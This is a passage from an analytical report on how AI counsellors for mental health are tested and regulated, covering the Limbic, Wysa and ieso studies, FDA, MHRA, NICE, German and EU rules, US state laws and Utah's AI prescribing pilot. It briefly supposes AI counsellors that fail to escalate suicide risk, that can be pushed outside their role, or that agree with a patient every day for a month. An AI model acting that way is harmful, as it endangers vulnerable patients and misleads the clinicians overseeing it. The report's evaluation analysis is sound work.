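These are very large differences for a homework app. The groups had similar ages and starting symptoms, and the researchers adjusted for symptoms, gender and sexual orientation. They could not adjust for enthusiasm, which could explain some of the difference, since patients who install an optional homework app are probably more enthusiastic than those who don't.

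The timing of the offer is also a problem, because anyone who missed the first session, or left therapy soon after it, had little opportunity to install the app and would usually count as a non-user. If 27 of the 94 non-users left this early, and everyone else dropped out at a rate of 20% with or without the app, the non-users' dropout rate would be (27 + 0.2 × 67) ÷ 94 = 43%, 23 points above the users' rate. Limbic would then have found the same gap even if the app had no effect. NICE warns against this type of bias, which arises when people join a group some time after follow-up begins. Comparing everyone offered the app with similar patients in groups that never heard of it would avoid the problem.

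Patients who completed more exercises in the app also attended more therapy sessions and recovered more often. But a patient who quits therapy in week two generally stops doing the homework as well, so attending therapy could have led patients to use the app more. The share of the app group using the exercises and lessons fell from 79% in week one to 19% in week six.

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, a randomized trial of the same app, app users improved no more than workbook users. Nobody in that trial had a therapist, and the app may work better when a clinician sets the exercises. Still, the result suggests that much of the difference among NHS patients came from which of them chose to use the app.

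Habicht and colleagues estimate that the higher recovery rate is worth £228 per patient, and they state that this assumes the app caused the entire difference. Limbic funded the study, and six of the seven researchers were its employees or paid consultants.

### Adding to clinicians or replacing them

Every patient in Limbic's study had a human therapist, so even a perfect version of the study could show only that patients do better with a therapist and the app than with a therapist and worksheets. It could not show how they would do without a therapist. The ieso program did replace most of the therapist's hours, but not the assessment or the support calls.

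| Use of AI | Fair comparison | What the study has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Added to a clinician | The same clinician without it | Better results, or equal results for less clinician time |
| Replacing most of a clinician's time | A full course with a clinician | Results not worse by more than the margin, counting all the remaining human help |
| Replacing the clinician | A full course with a clinician | Results not worse by more than the margin, with no routine human help |

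The clinician's experience matters even when the AI only supplements therapy. An app that reminds patients to do homework might help a novice's patients more than an expert's, because an expert may already be good at getting people to practise. Limbic's paper does not compare results by therapist, so it cannot show whose patients gained most.

### What service records show better than trials

Trials enrol few of the patients a service treats, while the service's own records cover nearly all of them. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* tested a chatbot called Wysa with people waiting for NHS therapy in London. The team screened 2,161 patients, invited 625 and randomized 76, of whom 30 were lost to follow-up. Depression scores improved by 2.6 points both with and without Wysa, but too few people remained to rule out a sizeable difference.

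Service records also include people whom studies exclude. ieso excluded anyone with panic disorder, post-traumatic stress, autism or several diagnoses at once, although patients in ordinary practice often have more than one problem. Once a service offers a program more widely, its records can show how such patients get on. The range of patients still depends on the service, and NHS Talking Therapies would have little data on psychosis.

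Records can reveal unequal access that a trial of volunteers tends to hide. Of ieso's participants, 89% were white, 80% were women and 68% had a degree, and advertising in a men's sports magazine changed this less than the team had hoped. In Limbic's study, every patient got the same offer, but 66% of the women took up the app compared with 52% of the other patients. A service that moved its homework onto the app would need to find out why uptake differed.

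Usage logs can cover much longer periods than the usual six or eight weeks. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty) used about 17 months of logs from a commercial app called Mental. Among 112 users, those who had long conversations in bursts averaged 2.7 on the GAD-7, while those who had short ones at regular intervals averaged 10.0. The company asked about symptoms only once, so it is unclear whether short, regular conversations did little good or anxious people were more likely to keep coming back. Repeated questionnaires, which NHS services already use, would show whether the anxiety or the pattern of use came first.

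Large samples matter most for studying rare harms. Limbic's 19,674 transcripts came from nearly as many people as a trial would need to detect a doubling of suicide attempts. But conversation logs do not show who later went to hospital or died, so researchers would have to link them to medical and death records, with patients' permission or another legal basis. They would also need a fair comparison group, which is hard to find because clinicians should send high-risk patients to a therapist instead of an app. This will make the app's users look safer regardless of the app's effect. Researchers would therefore have to match patients on past suicide attempts and current risk as well as on age and symptom scores.

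## How AI counsellors could be brought into mental healthcare

Several bodies decide separately when an AI counsellor is good enough for patients. Device regulators decide whether a company may sell it as a treatment, health services and insurers decide whether to pay for it, and legislators decide who may practise therapy. Professional associations advise clinicians on whether to use AI counsellors. These bodies ask for different evidence, and hardly any require a comparison with a clinician.

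### Medical device or wellness app

In the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. Two apps built on the same language model can therefore face very different rules, depending on what their makers claim. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page run by an app company, describes the wellness policy that FDA revised in January 2026. An app that offers help with stress can qualify under the policy, but one that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder cannot. By late September, FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

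A developer can avoid a trial by making weaker claims about its product. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a disagreement about this. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, told the committee that wellness products can stay low-risk under existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, called the distinction between wellness products and treatments flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users indicate suicidal plans supports her view, because ChatGPT is not sold as a treatment.

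### What FDA's advisers wanted

On 6 November 2025, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical language-model therapist that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical patient who has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try software. FDA then asked what would change if the company sold the product over the counter or to younger people.

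| Version of the product | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Prescribed to diagnosed adults | A comparator stronger than a waiting list, few exclusions, measures of daily functioning, a count of missed safety events, and testing that starts under clinicians' oversight |
| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Mild cases only, evidence equivalent to supervised use, a check on the diagnosis, and long-term safety data |
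| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression alone | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomized trials, and a way to stop or escalate |
| The same for several conditions | A very high bar, including long-term research and close monitoring in use |
| Prescribed to people of 21 or under | Large controlled trials in that age group, with continuous clinical oversight |

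The committee came closest to requiring equal performance when it discussed the over-the-counter versions, saying trials might need to show that a program working alone does as well as "a device that has human involvement". That device could be a program with a few support calls, like ieso's, so a company could meet the standard without testing its product against a full course of therapy. The committee also wanted independent investigators to run trials over a "substantial duration", but didn't specify how long.

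John Torous, a psychiatrist, questioned speakers at the meeting about waiting-list controls. He and Cipriani argue more bluntly in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* that almost anything beats a waiting list, so a trial with that control can show that a treatment is feasible but not that it works. This slightly overstates the case, since neither Anna nor Judith clearly beat a waiting list straight after treatment.

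### Examining programs as if they were clinicians

FDA's next public step was an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper covers all of medicine and does not commit the agency to any action. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses.

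The FDA suggests grading each function of a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An AI counsellor that tells a depressed person what to do next would probably rank high on both. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), written by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes some consequences of this approach. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as information. Reviewers would judge how whole conversations develop, because a chat can start with facts and drift into telling the user what to do. They would also count needless alarms as harm, so a program that recommended hospital for every veteran would fail.

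The testing would follow an approach that the FDA calls "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). A program would first be examined on up to ten elements, including how soon it escalates a developing emergency, whether emotional pressure can push it outside its role, and whether it stays reliable in long conversations. It would then undergo one or more tests closer to real care. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists these as retrospective evaluation on real patients' inputs, "shadow deployment", conversations with standardized patients, clinicians' judgements of cases, and prospective studies.

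Some of these methods are poorly suited to counselling. In shadow deployment, the program runs alongside real care and nobody acts on its output. This works for reading scans, but in therapy what the patient says next depends on the last reply, so a hidden program can be tested on only one reply at a time. Actors can sustain a conversation, but they don't have the depression that the program is meant to treat. Of the five methods, only a prospective study can show whether patients get better.

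For questions with no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This is the closest any regulator has come to asking for equality with clinicians. A panel of specialists would be much harder to match than the median clinician, who may be a trainee in a service staffed largely by trainees. Both comparisons assess the quality of answers, and rated skill is only loosely related to recovery.

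FDA also asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after launch. Innolitics favours the exchange, arguing that a trial tests one version of a program at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz doubts that FDA would follow through, because the agency has offered similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

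According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, formal policy could be months or years away. FDA's discussion paper leaves open which AI functions count as devices. FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, published its article *GenAI*.

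Meanwhile, FDA is clearing narrower products. In December 2025 it cleared one from UpDoc. According to Innolitics, the product uses a language model to hold the conversation and a fixed protocol to make decisions under a clinician's supervision. Moen lists four prescription digital treatments in psychiatry that FDA has cleared since 2024, none of which uses generative AI. FDA's TEMPO pilot for digital health devices includes depression and anxiety, but only for devices that support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The agency chose the pilot's first manufacturer in July (FDA (2026)).

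### Britain, Germany and the EU

The MHRA published guidance in February 2025 on which digital mental health products count as medical devices in the UK. This depends on the maker's intended purpose and how much the software does beyond storing or displaying information. Manufacturers need clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as they claim, and must report serious incidents once it is on sale. The MHRA does not specify a comparator or a length of follow-up for this evidence. When the guidance was published, makers of the lowest-risk devices could certify them without outside review.

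NICE asks for more, because it advises the NHS on what is worth using. Its evidence standards for digital health products put treatments in the highest of three tiers. Their developers should have a good comparative study in which the control group gets something like current care, and should agree a plan for tracking the product's performance. A much weaker product could pass if current care is a long wait rather than CBT from a therapist. In 2023 NICE let NHS Talking Therapies use several digital therapies for depression and anxiety while their makers gathered more evidence, on condition that a trained practitioner supported each patient.

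Germany goes furthest in paying for apps. Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe any app on a national list, and public health insurers must cover it. For a permanent listing, a company must show in a comparative study that patients do better with the app than without it. The control group may receive no treatment, ordinary treatment or another listed app, as long as this reflects what patients actually get. A company with promising early data can join the list provisionally for 12 months, extendable by up to 12 more, and finish its trial while insurers pay. Because the comparator is usually much weaker than a therapist, an app might qualify by beating a waiting list, but evidence that it only matched therapists would not be enough.

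The EU's AI Act adds duties to those in medical device law. AI software that needs outside certification as a medical device generally counts as high-risk, so its maker must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. None of these duties involves a trial comparing the software with a clinician.

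### State laws in the US

Several American states have acted without waiting for the FDA. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) names Illinois among them. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and for treatment plans that they review and approve, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation.

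Illinois's ban would apply to a program even if it had outperformed experienced psychologists in a perfect trial. Residents can still confide in a general chatbot whose maker doesn't offer it as therapy. The law therefore has the greatest effect on companies that openly aim to treat people, which are also the ones most likely to run trials.

Nevada also restricted AI therapy in 2025, barring companies from claiming that an AI can provide mental healthcare. Utah instead passed a law that year to regulate mental health chatbots. It requires companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI and restricts what they can do with users' data. It also offers companies a legal defence if they meet certain conditions, which include testing, before launch and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Companies that want the defence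 must therefore match clinicians on safety, but not on effectiveness. There is little evidence to show whether a chatbot meets this standard, because few studies have recorded harm with equal care for programs and therapists.

| Source of the standard | Comparator | Safety data | Follow-up | Equality with a clinician? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's advisers, 2025 | Better than a waiting list | Adverse events and missed warning signs | "Substantial duration" | No, but perhaps with a program that has human involvement |
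| FDA's discussion paper, 2026 | Clinician panel or median clinician, for open-ended answers | Tests of escalation, limits and false confidence | Monitoring after launch | Suggested as one option |
| MHRA | Not fixed | Clinical evidence and incident reports | Continuing surveillance | No |
| NICE | Current care | Depends on the product's risks | Agreed plan to track performance | Only if current care is a clinician |
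| Germany | No treatment, ordinary treatment or another app | Device certification | Up to 12 months to finish the trial, or 24 with an extension | No |
| EU AI Act | None | Risk management, logs and human oversight | Monitoring after launch | No |
| Illinois | None | None | None | Irrelevant, because AI therapy is banned |
| Utah's chatbot law | A licensed therapist | Testing before launch | Regular retesting | In risk only, for companies that want the legal defence |

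### Three stages of independence

Professional bodies mostly want clinicians to supervise AI. At FDA's meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. She called for human oversight, standard labels and restricted access to high-risk uses. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association wanted stronger evidence before and after launch, and a public list of cleared products so people can tell them from other products. Speakers for the Society for Digital Mental Health said AI should add to clinicians' work, not replace it. The American Medical Association has since called for oversight based on risk. FDA's minutes don't record any of the three mental health bodies asking for a trial comparing AI with experienced clinicians.

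Stade and colleagues describe how a program could become more independent, using CBT for insomnia as an example.

| Stage | What the program does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists | Collects the patient's sleep diary before a session with the therapist | Supervising it costs the therapist time |
| AI works under review | Drafts an explanation and a sleep schedule, which the therapist checks and adapts | A busy therapist approves drafts without reading them properly |
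| AI works alone | Delivers the whole course | It misses a suicide risk or gives harmful advice |

Stade and colleagues point out that in the middle stage, managers may give therapists more patients because AI is helping them, which leaves less time to check what the AI writes. They expect programs to manage structured treatments, such as CBT for insomnia or exposure for a specific phobia, well before they can adapt therapy to a complicated life. They leave open whether full independence should be the goal. It seems more realistic to limit the last stage, so that the program works alone only with defined patients on a defined problem and hands over everyone else.

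These stages are modelled on self-driving cars, and the FDA's committee also liked borrowing the car industry's levels of autonomy. Schuster objects that therapy is much less well specified than driving and harder to score. An engineer can check whether a car stayed in its lane, but two good therapists may disagree about whether to challenge a belief today or wait a fortnight.

### Utah's acne pilot

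Utah is already loosening oversight of AI in a simpler field. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

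The plan is easy to copy because it ties each loosening of oversight to a specific number of prescriptions. But the numbers are small. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error are compatible with a serious error rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%, which may be acceptable for a skin cream.

A similar plan for counselling would need to loosen oversight only after a set number of risk disclosures, rather than a set number of patients. In PSY-CHAI, about 10% of respondents reported suicidal thoughts at the end, so 100 patients might include ten people at risk. A program that responded properly to all ten could still have a failure rate of about one in four, since a program with that rate would have about a 5% chance of ten proper responses in a row (0.74<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.05). Even if it responded properly to all of the roughly 50 people at risk among 500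 patients, its failure rate could still be about 6%. Staged cases could make up the total if real disclosures are rare.

Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each. At ten seconds per exchange, a clinician could read one person's entire treatment in about 43 minutes, far less time than it takes to deliver a course of therapy. Recognising faults in the conversations is harder than reading them. Nolla's physician checks one decision for each prescription, while a counselling reviewer has to judge hundreds of replies. Most of those replies are defensible on their own, and the fault may be that the program has agreed with the patient every day for a month. Clinicians who rated chatbots' responses to suicidal users disagreed roughly a quarter of the time, even over short conversations.

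Weekly samples would also usually miss rare dangers. Suppose a service has 2,000 conversations a week, four of them dangerous, and a clinician reads 100 at random. The chance of seeing at least one of the four is about 19% (1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>). Reviewers should therefore also read every conversation the software flags and every one involving a patient whose scores are getting worse.

### What a service would have to arrange

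An NHS service that wants to offer an AI counsellor to people waiting for CBT first has to decide who is eligible. The FDA's advisers were more comfortable with AI counsellors for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They also wanted a clinician to assess each patient beforehand, partly to find physical causes such as a metabolic illness or substance use. A cautious service would begin with adults who have mild depression and no recent suicidal crisis, and widen the criteria as evidence came in.

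Every patient then needs a way to reach a person. The committee discussed a single button in the app that would call for help, and a crisis plan that the patient and their clinician agree in advance. Someone has to answer when a patient presses the button. A committee member asked how to stop companies from understaffing this service, and the app executive Chase Chick replied that regulators should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users. Services can start from the trial safeguards described earlier. They should also set a date by which anyone who hasn't improved sees a clinician, because these patients may never press the button.

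Responsibility for care involving AI counsellors is less settled. Torous and Cipriani noted that, as of August 2025, no chatbot provider would accept medical or legal responsibility for treating mental illness. At the FDA's meeting, Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team said developers should bear primary responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said the organisations that deploy AI usually carry the liability, because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice arrangements. A service should settle the division of responsibility in its contract with the developer. The developer could be responsible for the program's replies and updates, and the service for choosing patients and responding to alerts. A named clinician could be in charge of each person's care.

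Patients should know that they are using an AI, what it is for, who can read their messages and what to do in an emergency. The committee also wanted the label to explain how the makers had shown that the product works. For an AI counsellor, that should include who any human comparators were. But Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated advice, and that regulators may have to restrict what such systems do.

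Monitoring should cover recovery, deterioration, dropout, adverse events and excessive use, with separate figures for different groups of patients. These figures won't show whether the program caused any improvement. A stepped-wedge trial could help, a design that Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, described to the FDA's committee. Clinics adopt the program one after another in random order, and those still waiting serve as controls. If a service can't launch everywhere at once anyway, randomizing the order has little downside.

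Updates need their own tests. Suppose half of patients recover with the current version, and a new one lowers this to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the service needs

*n* per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

With 200 new patients a month, that takes almost eight months, by which time the supplier may have changed the model again. Simulated cases are much faster. About 370 test conversations per version would detect a rise in missed suicide risk from 2% to 6% with the same power, and a program can finish them in a day. The service should run these tests before the new version reaches any patient. To avoid the gradual decline called biocreep, it should judge the result against the pass mark set at launch, not against the previous version.

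All of this depends on knowing when the underlying model has changed. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate advance notice of changes with the model's supplier. FDA has raised the same problem and is considering voluntary confidential files in which model developers would describe their systems and commit to announcing updates. Jacobson wants developers to do the continuous testing while FDA audits how they do it. Researchers from MIT told the committee that outsiders should be able to test the live systems too, which seems wise because developers' own figures have often needed qualification.

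### Faster access or stronger proof

Those who want quicker approval point out that people already use language models for psychological support. Schuster cites a survey of 2,000 people in wartime Ukraine in which 3.9% had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist and 2.8% had turned to a language model for such support. Jacobson warned FDA that rigid rules, such as approving programs for one diagnosis at a time or only on prescription, could hold back purpose-built programs while people carry on using untested ones. Innolitics says the cost of premarket studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, and according to Torous and Cipriani, one of the first mental health chatbots withdrew its main product in 2025 partly because of regulatory challenges. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026)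 that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

Others think lax approval would make matters worse. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the committee that the FDA too often approves products before evaluating their problems, and that a company could then use the approval to defend itself against people its product had harmed. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor software that keeps changing, or that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning label. Committee members worried that poorer patients would get a program while others got a therapist.

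Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the committee that self-guided tools for depression and anxiety generally save money, while those combined with a clinician's care increase overall spending. Payers therefore have a financial reason to prefer the tools with the least human help, which the committee considered the most dangerous. So far, however, insurers favour prescription products that FDA has cleared and do not cover conversational programs that work alone, according to Bradley Karlin of the US health research agency ARPA-H.

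Much of the disagreement depends on what care a patient would otherwise get. An approved program should be compared with ChatGPT for someone who already confides in ChatGPT and will never see a therapist. The case for fast approval then depends on evidence that the program is better or safer than ChatGPT, which the trial of ChatMind against ChatGPT was too small to provide. If the patient would otherwise see a clinician, the program has to be compared with that clinician, and quick approval based on a trial against a waiting list could leave the patient worse off.

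Provisional approval, as in Germany, is a reasonable compromise if the deadline is enforced and the trial uses a comparator that patients would recognise as an alternative. Approval should also depend on protecting patients' access to human care. A service that offers an AI counsellor to people on a waiting list should not count them as treated, and anyone who tries the program should keep their place in the queue.
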